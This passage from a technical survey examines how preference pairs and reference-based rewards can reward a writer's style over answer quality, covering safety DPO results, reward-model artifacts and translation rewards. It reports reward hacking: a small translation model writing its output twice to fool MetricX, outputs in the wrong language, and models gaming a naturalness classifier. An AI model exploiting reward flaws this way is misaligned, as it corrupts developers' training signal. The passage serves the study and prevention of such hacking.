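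The last row of the table shows a way to limit what an authorship label can reward. Wiliński and colleagues trained a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's answers using eight features: two quality ratings, five topic proportions and length. They used the classifier's output as the reward and retrained the classifier as the model changed. A habit such as a favourite opening phrase can affect this reward only through those features. Because length is one of them, the model could still learn to match the length of the demonstrations even when that doesn't improve its answers.

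In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn that training a reward model on demonstrations paired with the language model's own answers invites reward hacking, because the two kinds of answer come from different sources. They instead take the rejected answers from the starting model and the chosen answers from a version fine-tuned on the demonstrations. These two versions produce answers in a similar style, so the answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. But the fine-tuned version will have picked up some of the demonstrator's style, so this probably reduces the problem without removing it.

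### Safety training with and without a comparison

The clearest evidence of harm comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on several kinds of preference pair, all using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They tested each model on 100 requests it should refuse and had GPT-4o rate how harmful its answers were. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the worst rating.

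| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who compared them | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Model's own | Nobody | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Nobody | 0.56 |
| A larger model's | Model's own | Nobody | 0.50 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | Reward model | 0.30 |
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Human-rejected answer from the dataset | People | 0.27 |
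| Best from a pool of 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the pool | Reward model | 0.26 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | Reward model | 0.16 |

The most useful comparison is between the two rows with human-chosen answers, which come from the same source. Replacing the human-rejected answer with the model's own raised the rate from 0.27 to 0.64. With 100 test requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 0.27 and 0.16 could be due to chance, but pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models.

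The name "human-chosen" is slightly misleading, because language models wrote the answers in this dataset and people only said which of two was better. The first row therefore pairs an answer that people preferred to another with an answer that nobody had looked at. It doesn't compare human writing with machine writing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues blame the mixing of answers from different models. But their methods often changed both the source of the answers and how they were labelled at once, and the table suggests that the labelling mattered more. Both pools mixed many sources, yet they did about as well as the human-labelled pairs when the best and worst answers were selected using a reward model. In all six models, the rate was higher for every kind of pair whose answers had not been compared than for any kind compared by a person or with a reward model.

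Another possible explanation has little to do with style. The models had already received some safety training, so many of their own answers may have been proper refusals. Marking those as rejected without reading them would teach a model to refuse less, especially if the dataset's chosen answer was merely the less harmful of two bad ones. This would explain the first row of the table well, but the GPT-4o row less well, because GPT-4o probably refused most of the harmful requests too.

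General ability seemed unaffected by the choice of pairs. On five standard benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 with every method. But those scores come from separate training runs on general prompts, so they don't show whether the models that became less safe kept their other abilities. They suggest that a developer who checked only general benchmarks could miss a loss of safety.

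### Looking for the trait that gave the writer away

Wang, Chen and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had learned a superficial difference. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and nearly all of the model's answers close to 0, but the scores overlapped much more when the model had written both.

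Across the six models and the different kinds of pair, harmful-response rates were lowest when the classifier separated the answers moderately well. When it separated them almost perfectly, the model could learn an obvious difference between them, and when it did badly, the labels may have been too weak or inconsistent to teach anything.

The kinds of pair that were easiest to separate were also the ones whose answers nobody had compared. This pattern fits the authorship explanation but doesn't prove it. A classifier can also succeed for a good reason, for instance if every chosen answer is a refusal and no rejected one is. High separability shows that the labels are easy to predict, but not which trait predicts them.

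The researchers next tried to remove three possible giveaways from the pairs with human-chosen answers. The starting rate of 0.51 matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Matched average lengths | 0.49 |
| Removed speaker labels, list marks and other formatting | 0.60 |
| Kept only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant | 0.53 |

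None of the changes helped. This may be because authorship leaves many traces, so the model can still use the others when one is removed. The problem could instead be the rejection of good refusals, which none of these changes addresses. The length control was also weak, since two sets of answers can have the same average length but very different distributions of length.

### Why more data may not separate quality from style

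It might seem that a reward model would work out which traits matter if it saw enough pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show why it may not. They assume that two things can affect a preference label: S, how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt, and A, any difference in features such as length or formatting that has nothing to do with the prompt. They call A an artifact. The probability that the first answer wins is

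$$\sigma(\beta_s S+\beta_a A+\alpha)$$

and ideally β_a would be zero. Suppose, however, that A is always exactly twice S in the training data. Then 3S, S + A and 1.5A are the same number for every pair. A reward model that uses only quality, one that uses both and one that uses only the artifact all fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind can't decide between them.

When a developer builds preference pairs from demonstrations and labels the answers by who wrote them, authorship predicts the label every time. In ordinary preference data, features such as length correlate less strongly with the label, but a model can still use them. If 80% of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, picking the longer answer would be right 80% of the time. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of chosen answers were longer.

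Their remedy is to add pairs that include answers written for other prompts. If only one answer in a pair addresses the prompt, it wins. If neither does, the label is a tie. A long, tidily formatted answer loses to a relevant one when it is off topic, so length and formatting become worse predictors of which answer wins.

To test this, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the same phrase to new answers at random and had the reward models pick the best. The model trained on the extra pairs picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

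The extra pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult conversations rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used both reward models to label pairs for DPO. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, the assistant trained on the new model's labels won 52.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, up from 33.5% for the assistant trained on the old model's labels, and its answers were 29% shorter than the other assistant's.

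This would probably help less with pairs built from demonstrations. The new pairs train the reward model to score irrelevant answers lower, even when they are in the demonstrator's style. But when both answers are relevant, the demonstration is still always preferred, so a reward model could fit all the data by favouring relevant answers and, when both are relevant, the one in the demonstrator's style. To rule that out, the data would need some pairs in which both answers are relevant and the demonstration loses.

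### When the writer is a guide to quality

Authorship labels work best when one writer is reliably better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with 21 sets of preference pairs, in which the chosen answer always came from the larger of two models. The gap in quality strongly predicted how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved, up to a point beyond which a larger gap brought no further benefit. One set helped less than its gap predicted. The paper suggests this could be a particular problem when both answers are much better than anything the trained model can write, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

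This is evidence against a rule that somebody must compare every pair. But the setup differs from the shortcut because another model wrote the rejected answers too. If the two models belong to the same family, they may write in similar styles, and quality would then account for more of the difference between their answers.

In translation, the reference is often not the better answer. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared references with translations by GPT-4 and ALMA-13B, an open translation model, using two reference-free metrics, XCOMET and a large version of COMETKiwi. The table shows how often each system's translation scored higher than the reference, averaged over five languages.

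| System and direction | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B, into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA-13B, from English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4, from English | 49% | 38% |

According to these metrics, always marking the reference as chosen and ALMA's translation as rejected would mislabel most pairs for translation into English. Xu and colleagues instead scored all three translations of each sentence, marked the one with the highest average score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and dropped the third. References made up 17% to 27% of the resulting data, depending on the language.

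Their training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), removes the frozen model from the DPO loss and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

The second term prevents the model from succeeding just by making the rejected translation less likely. For translation from English, CPO raised ALMA's COMETKiwi score from 82.7 to 85.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translations gave 82.4, and DPO on the same pairs gave 82.1.

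Xu and colleagues also replaced the rejected translations with damaged copies of the chosen ones, made by randomly deleting and swapping words. The COMETKiwi score then rose only to 83.1. A model can easily detect scrambled text without learning much about good translation, so this result fits the idea that models learn little from obvious differences.

Using the same metrics to choose the pairs and score the results could have inflated the gains, so Xu and colleagues also had four bilingual speakers rate 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 for the old model to 5.16 for the new one. The raters preferred the new model's translation in 37.5% of cases and the old model's in 22.2%, and rated the rest equal. The scale mainly measured how fully a translation conveyed the meaning, so we can learn little from it about naturalness.

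### An original mistaken for a poor translation

The sentences in Xu and colleagues' comparison with references, and in nearly all of their training pairs, come from FLORES-200, a collection of English texts that translators put into other languages. So for translation into English, the "reference" is the original text and the source is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this complication.

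Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as their example of a flawed reference. The Chinese source spells out the abbreviation as Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, and so does GPT-4's English version. The translator into Chinese added this information, a typical case of making a text more explicit in translation, but Xu and colleagues conclude that the reference left it out.

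The translator also seems to have misunderstood the sentence. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the English presumably means that this was his fifth council. In the Chinese, he is selected for the council, and GPT-4 repeated this. A metric that compares the English with the Chinese could not show that the original was right.

References may have done so much worse for translation into English partly because the metrics measure how well a text matches its source. Where a Chinese source was itself translated from English, a machine translation can match it more closely than the original English sentence does. Some pairs may therefore have trained the model to prefer machine translations to natural English. Comparing the answers in a pair is better than assuming which one wins, but the result depends on what the judge can detect.

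### How far the parallel with translationese goes

Authorship labels and overlap metrics can both reward a writer's habits, but they reward different ones. An overlap metric like BLEU rewards habits that a system shares with the translator, such as following English word order. An authorship label gives no reward for a habit that both writers share equally, because that habit doesn't help tell them apart.

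As a result, marking human translations as chosen wouldn't always make a system more literal. If the system is more literal than the translators, the pairs would push it towards freer wording. They would push it towards translationese only if it already wrote more naturally than the translators, as some systems trained with back-translation may. None of these studies tested this directly.

For AI assistants, translationese is only an analogy. Researchers know where translationese comes from, and they can measure it by comparing translations with text originally written in the same language. No equivalent body of text shows how an assistant's answers would look without the demonstrator's habits. Some of those habits, such as a clear layout, may also help make the answers good.

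The evidence about assistants is also less direct. Freitag and colleagues had linguists compare the fluency of systems developed on two styles of reference, whereas the studies of demonstration pairs measured benchmark scores, win rates and harmful responses. None checked whether the trained model had begun to write like the demonstrator.

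## Testing a reward for style bias and choosing a remedy

Developers can test whether a reward favours the reference style before they train on it. Most of the testing requires a few hundred prompts and the reward itself. Only the last step, comparing the reward with human ratings, has to wait until training has started.

### Record who wrote the references

For each reference, the developer notes who or what wrote it, the text's original language, and whether anyone edited it. If a model wrote it, the prompt and selection method matter too. In one prompt for WMT's model-written references, Kanojia and colleagues ask for a fluent, idiomatic translation that keeps the source document's structure exactly. A system that merges or splits paragraphs could lose points against such references even if its translation reads well.

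Choosing references with a metric can also link parts of a reward that look independent. For TranslateGemma, Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each source text and used MetricX, without references, to pick the best one. The chosen translations became the references for the chrF part of the reward, and MetricX was another part. An output could therefore be rewarded twice for any trait that MetricX overrates.

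If the developer has recorded who wrote each reference, they can average the reward separately for each writer. If a model's answers score well against references it wrote itself but only moderately against those by other writers, the reward probably favours a shared style.

### Change the style of the reference

Next, the developer keeps the outputs fixed and changes the reference. The developer scores several outputs per prompt twice, once against the existing reference and once against a version with the same content in a different style. This version can be a paraphrase of the reference for translation, or the same answer without headings or bold text for an assistant.

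A change in the order of the outputs' scores matters, but a fall in the scores doesn't by itself, because it may affect all outputs alike. Suppose a literal translation scores 0.62 with the old reference and 0.41 with the new one, while a freer translation scores 0.48 and 0.45. The literal translation ranks first with the old reference and second with the new one, although neither translation has changed.

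Any new reference will reorder some outputs, so the test needs a baseline. The developer can get one by scoring the outputs a third time, against a reference in the original style by a different writer. If changing the writer reorders 18% of pairs, style makes little difference when changing it reorders 20%, but clearly matters when changing it reorders 35%.

A developer can choose which features to vary by counting them in the references and in the model's outputs, then starting with the one that differs most. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses features that a program can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Tone is harder to count, but *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on a benchmark whose categories include assertiveness, an air of authority and flattery of the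 user.

### Score right and wrong answers in two styles

Changing the reference shows that style affects the order of outputs, but it doesn't show whether style can outweigh a mistake. To test that, the developer writes a right and a wrong answer to each prompt in the reference style, then writes the same two answers in another style. The table gives invented average rewards.

| | Reference style | Another style | Effect of style |
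|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Effect of content | 0.12 | 0.12 | |

Being right adds 0.12 to the reward, and matching the reference style adds 0.22. A wrong answer in the reference style therefore scores 0.60, while a right answer in another style scores 0.50. If the model sampled both during training, the reward would push it towards the wrong answer.

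A single accuracy figure could hide this. Suppose the difference in reward between two answers follows a bell curve across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The right answer would then score higher 99% of the time when only it is in the reference style, 79% when the styles match, and 25% when only the wrong answer is in the reference style. Averaged over the four style pairings, the reward would be correct 70% of the time, which might look acceptable.

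The reward passes the test if the right answer wins almost as often when only the wrong answer is in the reference style as when the styles match. Averages of 0.72, 0.70, 0.42 and 0.40, in the order of the table's rows, would meet that standard. Being right would add 0.30 to the average and the reference style only 0.02. With the same spread, the right answer would win 97% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on the style effect would be about 0.017, small enough to show that content matters far more than style.

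The result depends on how wrong the wrong answers are. Almost any reward gives an absurd answer a low score, so the wrong answers should contain mistakes like those the current model makes. The two styles should also be equally good. If blind raters prefer the right answer in the reference style, part of the 0.22 rewards quality rather than style.

*RM-Bench* (2024) uses a larger version of this design to test reward models. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected answers. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) says a language model made the two plainer versions by rewriting the Markdown answers. Pairing each chosen answer with each rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and the "hard" score covers the three in which the rejected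 answer has the more elaborate style. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered.

That result dates from 2024, so newer reward models may do better. The benchmark also tests for a general preference for elaborate answers, which is different from a preference for the style of a particular reference. To test for the latter, a developer with a reference-anchored reward needs to write a small set of answers.

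Rewriting an answer to change its style can accidentally change its content too. *BiasReducer* avoids this by selecting 1,000 pairs of unaltered chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one. But unaltered answers also differ in content, so the developer can't cleanly separate the effect of style from the effect of content. It makes sense to use rewritten answers to measure the effect of style and unaltered ones to check that it matters in practice.

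### Guess where each answer came from

If the reward comes from preference pairs, the developer can train a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by length, punctuation and function words, then test the classifier on new prompts. Accuracy close to 50% means those features don't predict which answer was chosen. High accuracy is a warning sign of style bias, as it was for the safety data with GPT-4o's answers marked as chosen, but it can have other causes.

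To find out whether the reward depends on the same traits, the developer can use it to score several answers from one model and have people rate those answers without seeing the scores. The reward has probably learned the demonstrator's style if, among answers with similar human ratings, its scores rise with the classifier's estimate of how likely an answer is to have come from the demonstrator.

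With translated text, such a classifier may rely partly on topic. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley and colleagues trained one classifier to separate original French news from English news machine-translated into French. They trained another to separate French news from the same news machine-translated into English and back, so both sets covered the same topics.

On human translations, the classifier that could use topics had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and the other scored 0.68. For German, the scores were 0.85 and 0.65. Topic is a likely reason for the gap, although text translated into another language and back may also resemble human translation less. Preference pairs mostly avoid differences in topic because both answers respond to the same prompt.

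### Compare the reward with blind ratings during training

A reward can pass all these tests and still fail in training, because the model may start producing kinds of output that nobody tested. At regular intervals, the developer should have people compare the current model's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which and without seeing the reference. If the reward keeps rising but the current model's win rate does not, the extra reward no longer reflects better answers. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points, so detecting smaller changes takes more comparisons.

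Researchers can use metrics and judge models between human evaluations. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate a text and then correct their own draft. Their reward added COMETKiwi to either chrF++ or BLEU, and they checked the results with XCOMET, which was not part of the reward. They also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro compare the translations with those of models trained by Feng and colleagues' method.

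For English to Finnish, Gemini preferred the new model's translation in 540 of 998 cases and the older method's in 310. For Chinese to English, its preferences split 459 to 453, although the new model scored 0.5 points higher on XCOMET. GPT-5.2's preferences for that language pair split 517 to 468. A small gain on a metric can therefore make almost no difference to a judge's preferences. Judge models also have their own stylistic preferences, so they can't replace the human ratings.

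### One reference-based reward among several

If the tests find a problem, the developer can reduce the influence of the reference without removing it. TranslateGemma's reward had five parts, and only one of them, chrF, used references. Google also instructed a judge model to mark any words in the translation that didn't sound like a native speaker's, unless the source was unnatural in the same place. The penalty applied only to the marked words, so the model got more precise feedback.

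Professional translators compared the largest TranslateGemma model, which has 27 billion parameters, to the Gemma 3 model it started from. TranslateGemma had clearly lower error scores in seven of ten language pairs and about the same scores in the two pairs with German as the target language. For Japanese to English, its error score was worse, at 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names.

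This is good evidence for the whole recipe but weak evidence for any one part. Google fine-tuned the model on translations before reinforcement learning, and its report has no comparison without the naturalness judge or without chrF. The judge was also the base version of the model being trained, so it might not mark phrases typical of its own writing.

Learned judges can also fail when used as training rewards. *GRRM* (2026) reports severe failures when translation models were trained on the scores of one generative reward model, particularly in translation out of English. The failures occurred even with a model that didn't reason before translating, so the weakness seems to have been in the reward model.

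### Removing the reference

Removing the reference stops the reward for copying it, but the model may find other ways to score well. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained multilingual models using only source sentences, with MetricX judging the translations, and found several ways to get high scores without translating properly.

The oddest exploit was writing the translation twice. MetricX can take a reference as part of its input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the translation matched perfectly. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did this in every case, though larger models didn't. Models also translated into the wrong language, repeated the source, added material or left some out. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 when the output should have been Chinese.

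Their fix adds a check on the language and a check on the words:

$$R=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\ q+20\,a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here q is the MetricX score, from −25 to 0, and a measures word alignment. A program pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output, and a is the harmonic mean of the share of output words with a partner and the share of source words with a partner. Extra material lowers the first share and omissions lower the second. The table shows results for LLaMAX3, a model with 8 billion parameters.

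| Training | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 |

People compared the fully trained model with the original in two language pairs. For English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and rated the two equal in 39%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. So the fix worked for languages where the original model was weak.

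Rewarding aligned words could bring back literal translation in a strong model. If aligned words make up half of a free translation and 80% of a literal one of the same length as the source, the literal version gains 6 points of reward, which is large on the 25-point MetricX scale. Embeddings can match some looser translations, which would reduce the gap.

Liu and colleagues also chose the weight of 20 by comparing outputs with human references. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased a multilingual version of BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5. They trusted BLEU more because training on one learned metric could inflate another. This choice is reasonable for weak models, but it lets the style of the references influence a reward that is supposed to work without them. They didn't measure naturalness, so the size of this effect is unknown.

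Some developers therefore keep a reference in the reward for protection. *Translation with Thought*, for example, added BLEU. This still partly rewards copying the reference, so the developer has to check how much BLEU influences the reward.

### Rewarding naturalness and accuracy together

A developer can also reward natural style directly. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, did this for books translated from English to Dutch. They combined a COMET score for accuracy, r_c, with a classifier's estimate of how natural the Dutch was, r_t:

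$$R=\frac{2}{1/r_t+1/r_c}$$

The reward is zero if accuracy (r_c) is below 0.85 or naturalness (r_t) is below 0.5. A translation with 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for naturalness gets a reward of 0.72. If a change raises naturalness to 0.90 and lowers accuracy to 0.86, the reward rises to 0.88. If accuracy falls to 0.84, the reward is zero however natural the Dutch is. The model can therefore trade accuracy for naturalness only while accuracy stays at or above 0.85.

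Lai and colleagues tried three classifiers, each based on a different definition of naturalness. In the table, a lower MetricX score is better, and a higher diversity score means a more varied vocabulary. The last column shows the share of sentences that a classifier labelled as original Dutch rather than human translation.

| System | MetricX | Diversity | Taken for original Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
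| Ordinary training | 2.66 | 90.4 | 28.1% |
| Reward for human over machine translation | 2.63 | 93.3 | 26.1% |
| Reward for original Dutch over machine translation | 2.75 | 91.8 | 28.7% |
| Reward for original Dutch over human translation | 2.83 | 91.0 | 34.0% |
| Tagged training text, no reward | 3.05 | 96.8 | 33.5% |
| Human translation | – | 96.0 | 32.9% |

Lai and colleagues consider the system in the second row the best because its vocabulary became more varied without a loss of accuracy. But the classifier labelled slightly less of its output as original Dutch than before. The reward seems to have reduced the features typical of machine translation and left those typical of human translation unchanged, or even increased them. A developer who wants to remove translationese in general would need a classifier trained on original text, and in this experiment using such classifiers reduced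 accuracy somewhat.

The limits on the reward mattered. When the team left out COMET and rewarded only resemblance to original Dutch over human translation, diversity collapsed to 26.8. During the main training they kept some ordinary training on human translations. Without it, the MetricX score of the system in the second row worsened to 3.06, and the share of its output classified as human translation rose from 33.4% to 52.2%. Some other measures of vocabulary got worse, so the model had probably learned to score well on the classifier.

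The reward also encouraged repeated punctuation marks, which the team removed afterwards. Apart from a few examples, nobody rated the translations by hand, so it isn't clear whether Dutch readers would notice the improvement.

### Tagging natural and translated training text

Tagging changes the training text but not the reward. Riley and colleagues used their classifier to label each French sentence in the training data as original or translated. They tagged the pairs with original French and used the same tag at test time to request natural French. The model had never seen natural English paired with natural French, but it could combine what it learned from the two kinds of pair.

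One model could now translate the same English in two styles, so comparing its outputs was an unusually clean test of BLEU. On source-original text, the model scored 44.6 BLEU when asked for translated style and 41.5 when asked for natural style. Raters preferred the natural version for fluency in 30.7% of comparisons and the translated-style version in 24.2%, though they agreed with each other only weakly. Both versions had significantly higher adequacy ratings than the output of a model trained without tags. The small difference in adequacy between the two versions was not significant.

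The tags have to mark the right trait. When Riley and colleagues assigned them by comparing the lengths of the French and English sentences, asking for natural French lowered BLEU on target-original text from 43.6 to 36.2. That text has natural references, so the score should have risen. The classifier-based tags did not improve BLEU for German, even though the German classifier was more accurate than the French one.

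In *A Natural Diet*, Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022) tagged training pairs using two language models, one trained on news originally written in the target language and the other on machine-translated news. A pair got the "natural" tag if the first model gave its target side a sufficiently higher probability than the second did. The table compares a system trained without these tags with the tagged system when asked for natural style.

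| Measure | English to German, untagged | English to German, tagged | German to English, untagged | German to English, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, source-original | 38.0 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| BLEU, target-original | 37.0 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Preferred for naturalness | 25.4% | 33.3% | 26.1% | 44.6% |
| Minor errors | 395 | 275 | 177 | 138 |
| Major errors | 113 | 132 | 55 | 75 |
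| Weighted error score (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

People preferred the natural style in both directions. The tagged system made fewer errors overall but more serious ones, which is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness. The weighted score improved for English to German but got worse for German to English, where omissions became more common.

Natural text also introduced problems. The German system made more spelling errors, such as *daß* for *dass*, because it had learned spellings that a reform has since made incorrect. In English, "in Bielefeld" became "in Bielefeld, Germany", which added a detail that an English newspaper might well include but the source didn't mention. A developer should therefore choose natural text that is recent and close in subject to what users will translate.

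### Measuring translationese directly

A developer can also test a reward with the translationese index that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. If the reward rises with the index among equally accurate translations of the same sentence, it favours translationese.

The index is most reliable when the difference is obvious. When five annotators all agreed on which of two ordinary machine translations had more translationese, the index matched their choice on 84.6% of pairs. When they split three to two, it matched the majority on only 57.8%. Other people's ratings of the same translations did little better on the split pairs, at 60%, which means much of the difficulty comes from how hard those pairs are to judge.

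A developer would probably need to retrain the index for each language. After training on Chinese, it separated literal from idiomatic translations with over 90% accuracy in Chinese, but only 79% in German and 82% in French. Asking a large language model directly is simpler, and Qwen2.5-72B matched the index on the pairs where all five annotators agreed.

Using the index as a reward would be riskier, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it. Language models wrote both the literal and the idiomatic translations behind the index, so a system trained to lower its index might learn the idiomatic style of those models. The index wasn't designed to check accuracy, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could score well. The index is more useful as a check that the system never trains on.

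### Matching the remedy to the failed test

After any change, the developer should repeat the test with right and wrong answers in two styles, because a remedy for one style bias can introduce another.

| What went wrong | What to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One writer or model produced most of the references | References from writers with different habits | Whether the new references really differ in style |
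| Changing the reference's style reorders the outputs | Paraphrased references, or a smaller weight on similarity beside a reference-free metric | Lost meaning, wrong language, additions and omissions |
| Wrong answers in the reference style beat right ones in another | A separate check of the facts, with no reward for answers that fail it | Whether the check itself depends on wording |
| A classifier can tell who wrote each answer, and the reward follows its guesses | Pairs of answers from the same model, with a person or a tested judge choosing between them | Whether the judge favours length or formatting |
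| The reward rises but human ratings don't | Going back to the last version that raters preferred, then repeating the other tests | Whether the ratings cover the prompts where the reward rose most |
| Translations are accurate but sound translated | Tagged training text, or a naturalness reward with a minimum score for accuracy | Serious errors, outdated spelling and added details |
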